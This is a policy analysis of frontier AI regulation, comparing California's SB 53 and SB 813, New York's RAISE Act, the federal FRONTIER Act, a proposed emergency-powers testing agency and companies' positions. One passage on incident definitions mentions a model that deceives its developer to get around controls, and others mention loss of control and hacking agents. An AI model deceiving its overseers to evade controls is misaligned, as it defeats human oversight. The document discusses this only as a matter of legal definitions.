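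The duty to follow the framework turns a promise into a legal obligation. A company that ignored the framework it had promised at Seoul faced only bad publicity, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million per violation and can also act against a company that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could lawfully make a change like Anthropic's, from a promise to pause to a promise to consider pausing.

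An earlier draft of the law would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*. The final law has no such requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification the state will probably enforce the law only in flagrant cases. The lack of verification is the main weakness of the approach, because officials mostly see what the company chooses to show them. SB 53 partly compensates by protecting employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities.

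New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It differs in four ways that affect enforcement:

- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further rules on reporting and publication, so it can ask for more without a new statute.
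- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.
- Penalties rise from up to $1 million for a first violation to up to $3 million for later ones.
- Large developers must register with the office and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more.

A developer that learns on 1 March that its model has caused such an incident must report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. But both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. In California, theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The only other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe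 materially more likely. A model that broke into another company's network but hurt nobody could easily fall outside all of these definitions.

Legislators behind these laws don't consider them sufficient. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead writers of three state laws on frontier safety urged developers to agree among themselves on a slower pace. They thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They asked for a voluntary agreement because no state law lets officials slow the whole industry.

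### Certification in return for legal protection

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets a stated standard. California's SB 813 began as a strong version of this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which the attorney general would approve private certifiers, and developers would have civil immunity for harm caused by models those certifiers had certified.

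Full immunity from lawsuits weakens a developer's financial reason to adopt safety measures. Suppose a measure costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million lawsuit from 4% to 2%. It saves an expected $4 million, so a developer that can be sued has reason to adopt it. A developer with full immunity saves nothing, so it has no financial reason to adopt the measure unless the certifier requires it. Under a weaker safe harbour, courts might presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise. If that presumption defeated half of all suits, the measure would save $2 million, still less than it costs. So unless the certifier knows about the measure and requires it, the safe harbour makes the model more dangerous.

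The bill changed substantially over the next year. The January version, described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the final text on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework, run by California's Government Operations Agency, for "independent verification organizations" that will assess AI systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

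If a voluntary certificate gives developers no protection in court, they will seek it for much the same reasons as any outside audit, chiefly to reassure customers and insurers. Developers with the weakest safeguards then have the least reason to apply. If the certificate does give protection, its value depends on certifiers that may be competing for the developers' business.

There may also be too few certifiers at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is no independent private market for checking AI developers yet. The paper proposes that the government do the checking first, gradually hand it over to approved private firms, and keep the power to step in.

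The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, goes further than SB 813 by making outside verification compulsory for the biggest companies. Officials would license the verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one and give it access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary mentions no immunity in return. A somewhat larger group of developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, a check that California left out.

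### Testing backed by emergency powers

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) responds to the June shutdown of two Anthropic models. Martijn Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, argues that officials had no trusted way to check the reported weakness and almost no options between a private request and a worldwide ban. He wants Congress to build an independent agency around CAISI and give it a range of responses.

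| What the agency finds | What it could do |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Require a repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Attach conditions to release, narrow access and require more logging |
| A dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Restrict the model temporarily and require repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | Issue an emergency order and begin a classified review |

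The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. After a credible warning of an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to issue written findings within 30 days of the order. The government would carry the burden of proof. A court could review an order, which would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

In June, Anthropic described the weakness as minor, while the White House's former AI adviser said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Under the table, the response would be a repair if Anthropic was right, and temporary restrictions or more if the adviser was right. The list of responses would not have settled that dispute, but the 72-hour check might have, because someone other than Anthropic or Amazon would have examined the evidence.

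Rasser wants the 30-day review to be mandatory, and says the June events show the voluntary approach "failing on its own terms". But Congress could enact the emergency powers and leave testing before release voluntary. That combination would be weakest for developers that had declined the tests. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would compare a new claim with results it already held, but it would have no earlier results for those developers.

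To keep the agency independent, he proposes fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, several competing evaluators, unclassified findings, public funding instead of industry fees, and an end date unless Congress renews it. He puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and cites proposals to give it $84 million to $100 million a year. He overstates his case when he argues that any risk of capture is "strictly less" than under the present system, in which a company's chief executive can phone a cabinet secretary. A captured agency with legal powers could favour the same companies for years, while a phone call affects one decision. His safeguards make capture less likely, and the written findings would make it easier to detect.

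The July FRONTIER Act would create similar emergency powers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days on a final one. A preliminary order could therefore last longer than the export controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days. Unlike in June, the secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out another improvised use of export law for that purpose.

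LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows the bill waiting in committee since 23 July.

### A voluntary trial that becomes law

The White House accord's voluntary steps could later become binding rules, since its text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A voluntary trial can show legislators which checks find problems, how much they cost and which terms are too vague to enforce, but only if someone publishes the results, which the accord does not require.

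SB 53 is the best American example of a voluntary practice that was tried first and then made law. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all developers were reporting consistently and fully enough. California then made the practice compulsory for large developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that this was a general pattern in the states, where modest bills that resembled existing industry practice became law and the strictest bills failed.

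The binding stage does not always follow the voluntary one, as Britain shows. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the testing institute more independence from ministers. In February 2026, his colleague Kanishka Narayan described to a parliamentary committee a system in which testing before release still depended on the companies' consent.

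The federal bills that followed the November elections (MONITOR, SAFE AI and a revised FRONTIER Act) would go well beyond writing the accord into law, because they would let officials block a model. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its summary lists SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law as targets. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

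The main weakness of a voluntary trial is that it usually has no end date. The FDA never finalised its plan to require notice of engineered crops. A legislature can avoid this by setting the end date in advance. Illinois made outside audits compulsory from 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare without leaving the decision to a later legislature.

### Escalating from persuasion to sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should begin with persuasion and become tougher only if a company does not cooperate. They drew the responses as a pyramid, with advice and discussion at the wide base, where most cases end. The levels above are warnings, fines, criminal penalties and, at the top, loss of the right to operate. If the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

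Persuasion takes few resources, and punishing a company that is willing to improve can make it defensive. But companies take persuasion seriously because they know penalties could follow. Regulators need the middle levels of enforcement because they will rarely use a drastic penalty for a small offence.

Suppose compliance costs a developer $10 million, and the regulator's only penalty is to ban a model, which would cost the developer $2 billion. If officials would ban a model for a minor violation only once in 500 cases, the expected penalty is $4 million, and the developer saves money by not complying. If officials could also impose a $20 million fine, and would do so in eight cases out of ten, the expected penalty from the fine alone is $16 million, so the developer complies.

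| Arrangement | Mildest response | In between | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical talks | Demands for information or access, orders to reduce a risk, fines of up to 3% of turnover | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| SB 53 | Public disclosure | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Public disclosure | $1,000 a day for failing to register, $1 million for a first violation | $3 million for a later violation |
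| Rasser's agency | Repair and monitoring | Conditions on release, temporary restrictions | Emergency order |
| US action against Anthropic, June 2026 | Private request | None | Licence requirement covering every foreign user |

Europe comes closest to the pyramid. Its approach will be tested when a developer refuses to change a model after the technical talks, because companies will then learn whether the AI Office is willing to go further.

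California's law provides mild sanctions but no severe ones. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while the Californian maximum is $1 million per violation. A prosecutor could allege several violations but could not use the law to stop a release. SB 813 relies on the certifier, whose natural sanction is to withdraw a certificate that developers are not required to have.

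In June, the American government had no measures between a private request and export controls, and by the former adviser's account, officials went straight from one to the other. Their later decision to relax the controls in stages fits the theory better.

Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the state punishes violations. Under California's SB 53, developers write their own frameworks and the state punishes violations, but no regulator approves the frameworks, so a developer that writes weak rules can easily obey the law. The FRONTIER Act would partly fill this gap by letting officials set minimum requirements for frameworks.

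The pyramid fits frontier AI poorly in two ways. A regulator can escalate only if it notices that a company is not cooperating, and much of the evidence is private. Escalation also takes time, which is harmless when a company files a report late but dangerous when it is about to publish the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks. Officials need the power to start near the top of the pyramid for releases that nobody can reverse.

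### Does volunteering prevent legislation?

A voluntary scheme can make a law seem unnecessary. The economic models described earlier show how companies can reduce the chance of a mandate by acting first, and the British and FDA cases fit that account. The history of SB 53 suggests that voluntary practice may also limit what a law requires when one does pass. California required developers to publish frameworks, as the largest already did, but dropped the requirement for audits, which were not yet part of those developers' practice. This does not prove that the voluntary frameworks caused the weaker law, since companies also lobby, and legislators may have thought there were too few auditors.

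Defenders of voluntary testing reply that a government can't write or enforce a good law until its staff understand the technology. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while they build their own abilities. The argument is strong on skills, because CAISI and UK AISI had to learn how to run cyber ranges, test safeguards and contain hacking agents. An authority that had to approve every model in its first month would have made its worst mistakes in legally binding decisions.

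But the reply supports testing more than it supports keeping testing voluntary. Officials would learn at least as much from compulsory tests, which would also cover the companies that now stay out. The advantage of a voluntary scheme is that it can start quickly. Britain had testers at work within months of the Bletchley Park summit, while American bills to require testing have waited in committee for a year or more.

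CAISI also has to retain its expertise until there is a law to apply it to, and turnover among its leaders puts that at risk. Congress could protect this expertise by giving the centre a legal basis and steady funding now, before deciding whether to require tests. Legislators could still decide either way later, but they would find it harder to argue that the government isn't ready.

### What the companies want from legislation

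Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all signed the accord, which includes a sentence about possible future laws, so none rejects legislation outright. Their own statements differ on how much power a law should give officials.

Anthropic accepts the most regulation. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would prefer a national standard. During the June shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord, he said how to address the risks was "still under discussion", as Rugaber and colleagues report.

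Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, also wants mandatory government testing before release.

OpenAI supports compulsory testing without a veto. Under the plan it published in June, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to meet its deadlines. OpenAI already gives CAISI access to its models, so the plan would add little to its own burden while extending the same duty to its competitors. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. This would have followed the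 European approach of accepting voluntary screening as proof of compliance. SB 53 adopted only a narrow version, which lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard.

Google signed the EU code in July 2025, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the code and the AI Act risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

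Nvidia mainly sells chips to the other companies, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has focused on whether the states or the federal government should make the rules. In December 2025 he said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt, and asked for a single federal standard. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given him much of what he wanted on frontier safety, but the revised bill would not.
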